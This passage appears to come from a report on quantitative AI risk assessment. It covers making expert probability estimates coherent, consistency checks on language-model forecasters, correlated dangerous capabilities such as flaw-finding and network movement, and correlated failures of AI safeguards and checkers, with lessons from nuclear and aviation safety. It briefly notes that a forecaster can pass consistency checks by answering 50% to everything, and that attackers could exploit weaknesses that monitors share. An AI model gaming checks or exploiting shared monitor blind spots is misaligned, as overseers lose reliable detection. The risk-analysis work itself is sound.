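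Large networks are also harder to check. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can handle easily, but 30 have more than a billion, so an analyst may have to test a large network in pieces. The program leaves out the independence claims that missing arrows represent, because including them would require multiplying unknowns together. To test these claims, the analyst can calculate other probabilities from the network and compare them with the expert's direct answers.

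### Finding the nearest coherent set

Asking the expert to reconsider is not always possible, because the expert may be unavailable or there may be hundreds of conflicts. Probability theory gives no rule for choosing which estimate to change, as the statistician Leonard Savage complained in a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote. Savage observed that in practice "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones."

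Lindley and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They compare the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not quite fit together. The analyst assumes that the expert has coherent beliefs and reports them with some error, and looks for the coherent set that requires the smallest total of squared changes. For P(L), the correction is approximately

(implied P(L) − stated P(L)) / (1 + P(V)² + P(not V)² + (P(L|V) − P(L|not V))²)

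which is −0.20 / 1.77, or −0.11. P(L) falls from 0.5 to about 0.39. The other three figures each rise a little, to about 0.46 for P(V), 0.65 for P(L|V) and 0.17 for P(L|not V). If the expert is surer of some answers than others, the analyst can give those answers more weight so that they move less.

Spreading the correction across the probabilities is sensible if the expert made small random errors in all of them, but it works poorly if the expert had one large misunderstanding. For example, if the expert forgot about stolen passwords, the right value of P(L|not V) is 0.43, but the calculation gives 0.17.

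Correcting every probability by the same amount can greatly distort the small ones. In another example from the same paper, a man's probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to 0.83. Sharing out the missing 0.17 equally adds 3.4 percentage points to each. The same correction would raise a 0.1% chance of catastrophe to 3.5%. Lindley and colleagues also describe a version that works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is the better choice for catastrophic risks because it makes much smaller changes to probabilities near 0 or 1.

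A panel's probabilities are harder to make consistent, because its members disagree and may not all have answered the same questions. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, look for a single coherent set of probabilities that best represents the whole panel's expertise. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind their method "minimal mutilation", meaning that the final set should differ as little as possible from what the experts said. The method could suit a large risk model whose organizers have divided the questions among several panels to avoid fatigue.

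Making probabilities coherent need not change them much. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but a computer found coherent sets of probabilities close to them.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

Coherence may also help analysts decide how much weight to give each expert. Cooke's classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions, which are hard to find for AI. Weighting by coherence needs only logically related questions, and the analyst does not have to know the right answers. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) uses several related forecasts from each person to set the weights. Someone whose probabilities for a complete set of mutually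 exclusive outcomes add up to 1.02 would get more weight than someone whose probabilities add up to 1.30.

The search for a nearby coherent set can be combined with weighting people's estimates by credibility. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports a test on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made for events related to the 2008 American presidential election. Weights based on two measures of each person's likely credibility made the results significantly more accurate than coherent adjustment with equal weights.

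Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that coherence weighting can work because getting some questions right depends on following the rules of probability, and because coherence can be a sign that a person knows the subject. They also found that the weighting sometimes reduces accuracy, especially in its most extreme forms. A statistician who knows nothing about malware may give more coherent answers than a malware expert who is bad at arithmetic. Nobody has tested whether coherent experts on AI risk are better informed, so it seems wise to keep the weights mild.

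### How averaging can mislead

Averaging experts' answers can distort those answers even when each expert is coherent. Suppose two experts each estimate the probability that a model has V and the probability of harm if it does.

| | P(V) | P(harm given V) | P(V and harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.8 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Expert B | 0.2 | 9% | 1.8% |
| Average | 0.5 | 5% | 1.3% |

The averages are inconsistent, since 0.5 × 5% is 2.5%, not 1.3%. An analyst who averages the conditional probabilities gets P(harm|V) = 5%, while one who averages the joint probabilities and then divides by P(V) gets 1.3% / 0.5, or 2.6%. A company with a 3% limit would need safeguards for models with V under the first estimate but not the second.

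Averaging the conditionals gives A and B equal weight, while averaging the joint probabilities gives A four times as much weight as B, because A thought V was four times as likely. Once tests confirm that the model has V, A's extra weight is reasonable if guessing better about V is a sign that A also understands the risks better. If predicting what a model can do is a different skill from judging what criminals would do with it, equal weights make more sense, and 5% is the better estimate of P(harm|V).

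Using 5% in the network with the average P(V) gives a 2.5% chance of V and harm together, which is higher than either expert's own estimate. If A had said 9% and B 1%, their joint estimates would have been 7.2% and 0.2%, which average 3.7%, but averaging the table entries would still have given 2.5%. This second case is more worrying because it understates the risk when the same people think a capability is both likely and dangerous.

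Many risk models average the experts' answers one table entry at a time, so the problem could easily arise. The safest approach is to run the whole network separately with each expert's figures and average the final results. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that when some experts are incoherent, repairing each expert's estimates and then averaging them can give a different answer from averaging first and then repairing the result. An analyst should choose the order before seeing which one favors a release.

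### The tolerance that each threshold implies

The same kind of check works on a whole safety framework. Every capability threshold implies a risk limit between the larger of the two risks that the people who set it accept (just below the threshold, and at the threshold with safeguards) and the risk they refuse (at the threshold without safeguards). The invented estimates below cover three thresholds, in percentage points of added yearly risk, and all refer to the same size of harm.

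| Threshold | Just below | At the threshold, no safeguards | At the threshold, with safeguards | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| AI research | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.30 |

No single limit fits all three. The company accepts an added risk of 0.15 points from cyberattacks but refuses 0.08 points from biological weapons, although the harm would be equally large. It could lower the cyber threshold or raise the biological one. It might also discover that one of its risk estimates was wrong.

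Tolerating different levels of risk is not incoherent in de Finetti's sense, because a limit expresses a value, not a belief. A company might accept more risk from cyber models because they also help defenders find and fix flaws. But it should make that argument openly, and without this calculation it may not realize it needs to. OpenAI's framework would be a good one to check because its three High thresholds share one definition of severe harm, though outsiders would have to supply the risk estimates.

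### Language models as forecasters

Coherence is easy to test when language models stand in for scarce experts, because a model can answer thousands of redundant questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten checks to the models of that time. It counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half the time when asked about events and their opposites. On the check that P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(A and B), it failed 41% of the time with questions from forecasting websites and 66% of the time with questions based on news articles.

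Models that were more consistent on that conditional check also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Across models, the correlation between this score and the size of the violations was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check on opposites was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a few models, and part of the relationship may exist simply because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

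Newer models are considerably more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. Each model read a set of records, such as a news source's past reports, and had to infer something the records did not state, such as whether the source was careful. In separate conversations, it then gave the overall probability of an event and the probabilities needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the stated and calculated probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger differences that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

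Within every model, errors tended to be larger when the answers conflicted more, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two answers differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted badly, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer tended to be better. Risk modelers usually trust the calculated figure, and these results suggest they should check whether it is the more accurate one. Potash's test left out events with true probabilities below 10%, so it provides little evidence about how well the models would handle rare catastrophes.

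Making forecasts consistent does not always make them much better. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that automatically corrected inconsistencies among its probabilities. It became more consistent on the checks it was correcting for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer groups of related questions, then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each group's answers and revise the probabilities together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. Giving the smaller model the probabilities without the reasoning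 improved it by 2.7%.

The result concerns AI forecasters, but it supports asking human experts to explain a conflict before anyone corrects it mathematically. Most of the gain came from the reasons, which a purely numerical correction does not use.

### Coherent estimates that are wrong

Yuan and colleagues also tried a language model without the special training. Its revised forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse than that of the inconsistent originals. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. Training a model to be consistent could therefore teach it to pass the checks without learning anything about the world.

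Lindley and colleagues distinguish coherence from accuracy and from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A weather forecaster who always gives rain a 2/3 chance and dry weather a 1/3 chance is coherent, even if it rains on half the days.

The same problem is more serious for catastrophic risk. Dividing every probability of harm in a coherent set of estimates by 100, and adjusting the probabilities of no harm to match, leaves the set coherent. The reverse conditional P(V|harm) also stays the same, because P(harm|V) and P(harm) fall by the same factor. An expert who underestimates criminals' chances of success by a factor of 100, and reasons consistently from that belief, will therefore pass every consistency check.

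The checks also cannot find a route to harm that is missing from the model. If the expert and the analyst both forget about stolen passwords, the direct and calculated estimates of L will both omit them and may still agree perfectly.

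## Capabilities that arrive together and safeguards that fail together

A company can have a complete and coherent set of estimates and still misjudge a model if it considers each capability separately. V is again the ability to find unknown flaws in software, and L is the ability to move through a company's network. In a new invented example, the yearly probability of severe harm is 0.1% if a released model has neither ability, 0.2% if it has one and 3% if it has both. The company tolerates 0.5%. An analyst who considers each ability alone gets 0.2%, which is acceptable, so the company sets no threshold for either. It could then release a model with both, at six times the risk it tolerates.

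The problem also affects models that nobody has tested yet. Suppose V and L each have a 30% chance of being present. The expected harm depends on how often they occur together, and the two 30% figures leave that open. If their correlation is r, where 0 means independent and 1 means always together, then

P(V and L) = 0.3 × 0.3 + r × 0.3 × 0.7

| Relationship between V and L | Chance of both | Chance of exactly one | Expected yearly harm |
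|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 42% | 0.40% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 21.6% | 16.8% | 0.74% |
| Always together | 30% | 0% | 0.97% |

An analyst who assumes independence would approve the release, but the true risk exceeds the limit if the correlation is above about 0.17.

The three results all come from one formula, in percentage points:

expected harm = 0.16 + 2.7 × P(V and L)

The 2.7 is the interaction between the abilities, which is the harm with both plus the harm with neither, minus the harm with only V and the harm with only L (3 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2). If a pair has no interaction, correlation does not change the expected harm. If two abilities are substitutes, such as two hacking tools that work on the same badly defended companies, the interaction is negative and a higher correlation lowers the expected harm. Analysts can therefore find the pairs with large interactions first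 and study correlations only for those.

### How closely AI capabilities move together

Nobody has published correlations for abilities like V and L, but scores on ordinary benchmarks are plentiful. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as math and coding.

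Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such a pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts this number into an expected score. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, the number predicts scores well but cannot fully describe what a model can do.

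Much of this correlation exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. A company assessing a new model already knows that it is new, so it needs the correlation among models of the same generation, which is probably lower. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divides models by release date and examines their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the main factor explained 92% of the variation, and the average correlation was 0.90. Among four models from late 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, the figures were 64% and 0.43. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the correlation to fall when companies start to specialize.

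Some abilities do develop ahead of others. In Krakauer's data, the reasoning models stood out more on hard math and science than on general knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller factor behind benchmark scores. Models that rate highly on it are good at agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve tools, but weak at vision and math. The factor is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which often have this profile. It was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a model could learn to move through a network before it could find new security flaws.

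Other researchers have found more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) split broad abilities such as language understanding into several narrower skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three correlated factors. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, so finding several factors is no reason to assume they are independent. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to sets of tests that do not cover the full range of abilities.

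To use these score correlations in the example, an analyst has to convert them into the chance that a model has both abilities. Suppose the scores follow a joint bell curve and the top 30% of models on each test have the ability. A rank correlation of 0.68 then means that 19% of models have both, and the expected harm is 0.67%. With Krakauer's 0.43, about 15% have both, and the expected harm is 0.56%. The company would exceed its limit either way. These benchmarks did not measure flaw-finding or movement through networks, so the figures are only a starting point for experts. Even so, independence looks like a poor default.

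### Four ways to model dependence

The analyst can add the shared cause to the network as a variable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is a large advance in general ability. V and L each have an 84% chance of being present if it is, and a 7% chance if it isn't. If V and L are independent once we know whether the advance is large, these figures reproduce the 0.6 correlation almost exactly. Experts provide five probabilities, plus two for every further capability, and never have to consider two capabilities at once.

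*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) recommends such auxiliary variables when they are easier to judge than the dependence itself. A shared parent seems a natural choice for AI because benchmark scores have a large general factor, but it may not explain all of the dependence. If developers train some models on records of real network break-ins, V and L could remain related even among models of equal general ability, and would then need a second shared parent.

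Experts can instead answer conditional questions in sequence, estimating P(V), then P(L|V) and P(L|not V). Answers of 30%, 72% and 12% again imply a correlation of 0.6. A third ability, such as staying hidden, requires four more probabilities, one for each combination of V and L. For abilities measured by scores, a typical question is, "Suppose the model scored above your median estimate on both of these tests. What is the chance that it will also score above your median estimate on the third?" In the studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, experts became more uneasy as the list of conditions grew.

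A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. It lets the analyst first estimate how likely each capability is, then estimate how the capabilities move together. Experts usually supply a correlation, and the analyst chooses the copula's shape. Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the tools for AI risk but warn that choosing an appropriate one can be difficult. The choice matters most for rare capabilities. The Gaussian copula comes from a joint bell curve. The Gumbel copula makes extremely high values more likely to occur together, even though both copulas have the same rank correlation in this comparison (a Kendall's tau of 0.49).

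| Chance of each capability | Chance of L given V, Gaussian copula | Chance of L given V, Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 68% |
| 5% | 39% | 59% |
| 1% | 27% | 58% |

The Gaussian and Gumbel copulas give nearly the same figure for common capabilities, but for capabilities with a 1% chance the Gaussian figure is less than half the Gumbel one. The correlation does not help to choose between them, so the analyst also has to ask about extreme cases. Werner and colleagues describe a method for this that actuaries found easy. To apply it to AI, an analyst would suppose that a model has exceptional flaw-finding ability and ask experts for the possible causes. They might think there is a 60% chance that the cause was a jump in general ability, which would bring exceptional L 80% of the time, and a 40% chance that it was specialized training, which would bring it 10% of the time. The chance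 of exceptional L is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%, which is much closer to the Gumbel figure.

A non-parametric Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables, in which each variable has its own distribution and each arrow has a Gaussian copula (TU Delft, *Non-parametric Bayesian Networks*). Experts provide one rank correlation per arrow. If a variable has several parents, each correlation after the first is conditional on the earlier parents. A theorem in *Non-parametric Bayesian networks* (Hanea, Morales Napoles and Ababei, 2015) guarantees that experts can set these correlations independently of each other and that the correlations determine a single joint distribution.

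A plain table of correlations can contain values that contradict each other. If V has a correlation of 0.9 with both L and the ability to stay hidden, the correlation between those two must be at least 0.62, so an expert's estimate of 0.3 would be impossible. The network prevents such contradictions, but its Gaussian copulas may underestimate how often rare capabilities occur together.

The amount of work for experts varies greatly. These are the requirements for ten capabilities:

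| Method | What experts provide |
|---|---|
| One shared yes-or-no parent | 21 probabilities |
| Every conditional question in sequence | 1,023 probabilities |
| Gaussian copula | 10 probabilities and 45 correlations |
| Non-parametric network, at most two arrows into each variable | 10 distributions and up to 17 correlations |

### Worst-case bounds

If nobody can judge the correlation, the analyst can still calculate the highest and lowest possible risk. In the example, P(V and L) must be between 0 and 30%, so the expected harm is between 0.16% and 0.97%. Whatever the correlation, a company could release the model if its limit were 1% but not if it were 0.1%.

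A company with a limit of 0.5% needs to know more, but not necessarily the exact correlation. The harm reaches 0.5% when P(L|V) is about 42%, so the company only needs to ask experts whether the chance of L in a model with V is clearly above or below 42%. If they are confident only that it is no lower than the usual 30%, the lower bound rises to 0.40%, which does not show whether the harm is within the limit. The cautious choice is then to assume the upper bound until someone has tested the model.

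Always occurring together is the worst case only for abilities with a positive interaction. For substitutes, risk is highest when the abilities occur together as rarely as possible. The bounds also assume that the 30% estimates and the harm figures are correct.

### How well people judge dependence

People seem to judge dependence better when the question is simple. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and participants found it the least difficult. Werner and colleagues report that estimates of joint probability, the chance that two things are both true, were the least accurate. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth. This is a problem for risk models, which need both joint and conditional probabilities.

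The participants were business students who judged familiar pairs, such as height and weight or the prices of different stocks. People have seen thousands of tall and short adults, but few experts have seen more than a handful of models with dangerous capabilities. In another study that Werner and colleagues describe, 14 experts judged relationships between air pollutants. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but on average those who gave conditional probabilities were more accurate. The two groups worked with different versions of the model, so the results don't show which method is better.

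It therefore makes sense to ask experts for both a correlation and a conditional probability, then compare them. If an expert gives a correlation of 0.6, which implies that P(L|V) is 72%, but estimates P(L|V) at 40%, the two answers conflict. Clemen and colleagues found that accuracy can improve when one person's answers from several methods are averaged, or when the person is trained in a method. Large conflicts still need to be explained before the answers are averaged.

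Werner and colleagues describe a calibration score for seed questions about dependence. It equals 1 when an expert's judgments match the real dependence exactly and falls as they move away from it. In a study of how the amount of rain relates to its duration, experts' answers combined according to this score outperformed those of the individual experts. For AI, analysts could ask experts to estimate the correlation between unpublished results on two benchmarks across the current year's models.

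### Safeguards with shared weaknesses

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, which protect people only if they do not all fail on the same attack. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, both fail 1% of the time. The beta-factor model, a standard method in reliability engineering, assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats both. With a failure rate of p for each,

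P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 10%, the shared cause contributes 1% and independent failures contribute 0.81%, for a total of about 1.8%. A third safeguard with the same shared cause would reduce the total only to about 1.07%, and adding more would never bring it below 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together.

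Experts who cannot put a number on β may find words easier. A scale from research on human error, which Werner and colleagues also describe, converts a verbal rating into the chance that B fails given that A has failed:

P(B fails | A fails) = (1 + K × P(B fails)) / (K + 1)

K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is about 1.5% with low dependence, 2.3% with medium and 5.5% with high. These values of K were chosen for human error, and nobody has established that they suit AI safeguards.

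Recent work suggests that safeguards' failures overlap substantially. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and concluded, from an exploratory analysis, that the cheap and widely used ones share almost all their weaknesses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and found that both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of nearly one half. An AI checker paired with a rule-based one came close to independence. Some of the overlap may come from cases that are hard for any checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a β measured on one generation may be too low for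 the next.

These differences can decide whether a commitment works. Suppose the company wants safeguards to bring the yearly risk from a model with both V and L down from 3% to 0.2%, the risk it accepts from a model with only one of them. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would leave a risk of 0.13% if they failed independently, 0.15% with a β of 10%, and 0.24% with a β of 47%, which would miss the target. This calculation assumes that attackers cannot search for the shared weakness. If they can, ordinary tests underestimate the failure rate.

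A weaker safeguard of a different kind can therefore protect more than a stronger one of the same kind. If two similar safeguards each fail 10% of the time and have a β of 47%, they fail together about 5% of the time. Replacing one with an unrelated safeguard that fails 20% of the time cuts this to 2%.

### Thresholds for combinations

The simplest rule for the example is to require safeguards for any model that has both V and L. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity already works somewhat like this, because a model that can devise and carry out a whole attack must have several abilities at once. Testing the whole attack also gives direct evidence about the combination, so evaluators do not need to estimate a correlation. However, a model may fail such a test because it lacks one minor skill, which a user or a small update could then supply.

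If abilities come in degrees, the company can lower the threshold for one as the other improves. The following invented figures give the yearly risk of harm for every combination of V and L, both graded from 0 to 3.

| | L at 0 | L at 1 | L at 2 | L at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V at 0** | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| **V at 1** | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| **V at 2** | 0.15% | 0.40% | 1.20% | 2.00% |
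| **V at 3** | 0.20% | 0.80% | 2.00% | 3.00% |

With a limit of 0.5%, V needs no threshold if L is at level 0. The threshold for V is level 3 if L is at 1, level 2 if L is at 2, and level 1 if L is at 3. In this table, the rule is to require safeguards whenever the two levels add up to 4 or more, which is easy to publish and check. A company with separate thresholds at level 3 would release a model with both abilities at level 2, even though the risk is more than twice its limit.

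Finding one ability also changes how much evidence the company needs about the other. In the original yes-or-no example, a model without V is within the limit whether or not it has L. Once tests confirm V, the expected harm is 0.2% + 2.8% × P(L|V), so the company must show that P(L|V) is below about 11% to stay within the limit.

Dependence makes this harder to show. Suppose a test for L misses 10% of the models that have the ability and wrongly passes 20% of those that lack it. If V and L are independent, a model that fails the test has about a 5% chance of having L, down from 30%, and the company can release it. If their correlation is 0.6, confirming V raises the chance of L to 72%, and failing the test lowers it only to about 24%. The company then needs more tests or has to treat the model as having both abilities.

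With ten capabilities there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many for each to have its own threshold. The company can set combined thresholds only for groups with large interactions and use ordinary ones for the rest. It should also count capabilities that attackers can get elsewhere. If a rival already sells a model with L, an attacker can use it alongside this company's model with V, and a rule based only on one model's capabilities would not cover the combination.

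## What nuclear and aviation risk analysis learned

Until 1966, American nuclear regulators judged reactors by their barriers. The last barrier was the containment building, a sealed shell around the reactor. As long as it held, even the worst accident would harm nobody outside, so regulators could approve a plant without knowing how likely an accident was. That year, experts reviewing two large reactors realized that a melting core might breach both its steel vessel and the containment building. Engineers now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how much trouble they had estimating the probability.

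Estimates from the mid-1960s ranged from one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation to one in 10 quadrillion years. A few years later, General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut itself down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Outside experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One of them had allowed for common causes of failure, such as a defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in one week.

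### The Reactor Safety Study

The first serious attempt at an overall figure for reactor risk was the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led about 60 people on the study for three years.

They combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the parts that could have caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, at 3% each, or if a valve they share sticks, at 0.1%. The fault tree gives

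P(cooling fails | pipe breaks) ≈ 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.0019

and the event tree multiplies this by 1 in 1,000, for about 1.9 melted cores per million reactor-years. The valve accounts for slightly more than half of that, although it is thirty times as reliable as either pump. An engineer who looked only at the parts that fail most often would have replaced the pumps.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, much more often than the one in a million that the authorities were used to assuming. The team also estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that 100 reactors together had a one in a million chance per year of causing an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths, about the same as the chance of an equally deadly meteorite strike. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

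The ranking of causes was as surprising as the total. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

### Withdrawal and revival

Members of Congress complained about the study, especially its confident executive summary, and the NRC appointed seven outsiders to review it. In their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. However, they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, and they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody had a good way to quantify failures with a common cause. The study also gave operators no credit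 for improvising in an emergency, which pushed its estimate up. The reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a meltdown was much rarer than experience alone could establish.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. The staff instructions that Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent to Congress allowed staff to use the methods to compare accident paths or alternative designs. Staff could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. Choosing between two safeguards for an AI model is the kind of comparison the NRC allowed, but deriving a capability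 threshold from a risk limit requires an estimate of absolute risk.

*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the NRC, says that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general name for these methods, was "dead" for two months. Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a stuck valve, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of a melt.

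The accident fit the study's absolute estimate less well. American plants of this type had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only 2%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was about 10%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, but it is consistent with the reviewers' complaint about the error bands.

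### From a limit on deaths to a limit on core damage

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island prompted the NRC to set safety goals, which it issued in 1986. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) notes that the policy was not a regulation, though it influenced later regulatory decisions. Under the NRC's numerical objectives, nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A matching objective covers cancer deaths.

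Nobody can observe additions that small, so the NRC also set limits on events that come earlier in the chain. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives the two figures. Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, as a surrogate for cancer deaths. A large early release of radioactivity should happen no more than once in 100,000, as a surrogate for sudden deaths. The reasoning rests on a conditional probability:

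P(death) = P(core damage) × P(death | core damage)

The limit on core damage is strict enough only if the last term is small enough, and WASH-1400's figures for ordinary risks give an idea of how small.

| | Sudden death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly risk per person | 1 in 1,600 | 1.7 in 1,000 |
| Allowed addition (0.1% of that) | 0.6 in a million | 1.7 in a million |
| Surrogate event | large early release | core damage |
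| Yearly limit on the event | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest P(death given event) that stays within the goal | 6% | 1.7% |

EPRI adds that the NRC chose the surrogate limits to leave some margin.

This is the closest engineering parallel to deriving a capability threshold. Core damage is easier to analyze than deaths because it depends on pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, and an analyst doesn't have to model the wind, the evacuation or the biology of radiation. Similarly, a company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to model the attackers. The company can also test for a capability directly, whereas an engineer has to calculate the frequency of core damage.

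A limit on core damage relies on an assumed value of P(death | core damage), and that assumption is easy to forget. If the probability doubled because a city grew up around the plant, the limit would stay the same but allow twice the risk of death. The assumption is also specific to a technology. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) discusses what to use for new kinds of reactor, since the NRC developed its surrogates for conventional water-cooled ones. An AI threshold based on what a chatbot can explain to a novice may likewise be of little use for a system that carries out the work itself.

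### NUREG-1150 and the width of the estimates

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. Its organizers took the Lewis group's criticism seriously, and *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* counts the resulting procedure for questioning experts among the study's main contributions.

The NRC assembled seven panels of three to ten experts to answer questions with little data. The experts practiced on questions with known answers, then had one to four months to study the real ones, run calculations and break each problem into parts. They met to discuss their methods but did not share their probabilities, which each expert gave in a private interview. Each later checked the write-up. The analysts weighted all the experts equally, unlike in Cooke's model. AI risk studies have so far given experts much less time, with participants in the malware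 pilot having two hours.

Even after all this work, the NRC's 5th and 95th percentiles for core damage from failures starting inside the plant differed by a factor of 10 to 100. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the median was around one in a million reactor-years, but the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The analysts therefore recommended checking how much of the distribution lies below a limit instead of comparing the limit with a single number. They also advised caution with any estimate below 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, because events that nobody had included could easily outweigh it.

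Earthquakes show why. In one of the study's example displays, the estimated rate of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years is 4.1 from failures inside the plant and 19 from earthquakes, under one of the two earthquake models in use. The Lewis group had been right to doubt that earthquake risk was negligible.

The study was more successful at helping engineers decide what to fix. At the Surry plant in Virginia, analysts now knew that pump seals could leak, so their estimate of how often small leaks begin rose tenfold. Yet the estimated risk of core damage was lower than in 1975, partly because the owner had connected the backup systems of the site's two reactors. Loss of electrical power had replaced leaks as the main danger.

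### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require that each failure that could destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once per billion flight hours. They also worked backwards from harm to set this limit. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators therefore set a target of one accident per 10 million hours from system failures. They assumed that an aircraft has around 100 potential failures that could destroy it, and allotted each a hundredth of the target rate, or one per billion hours.

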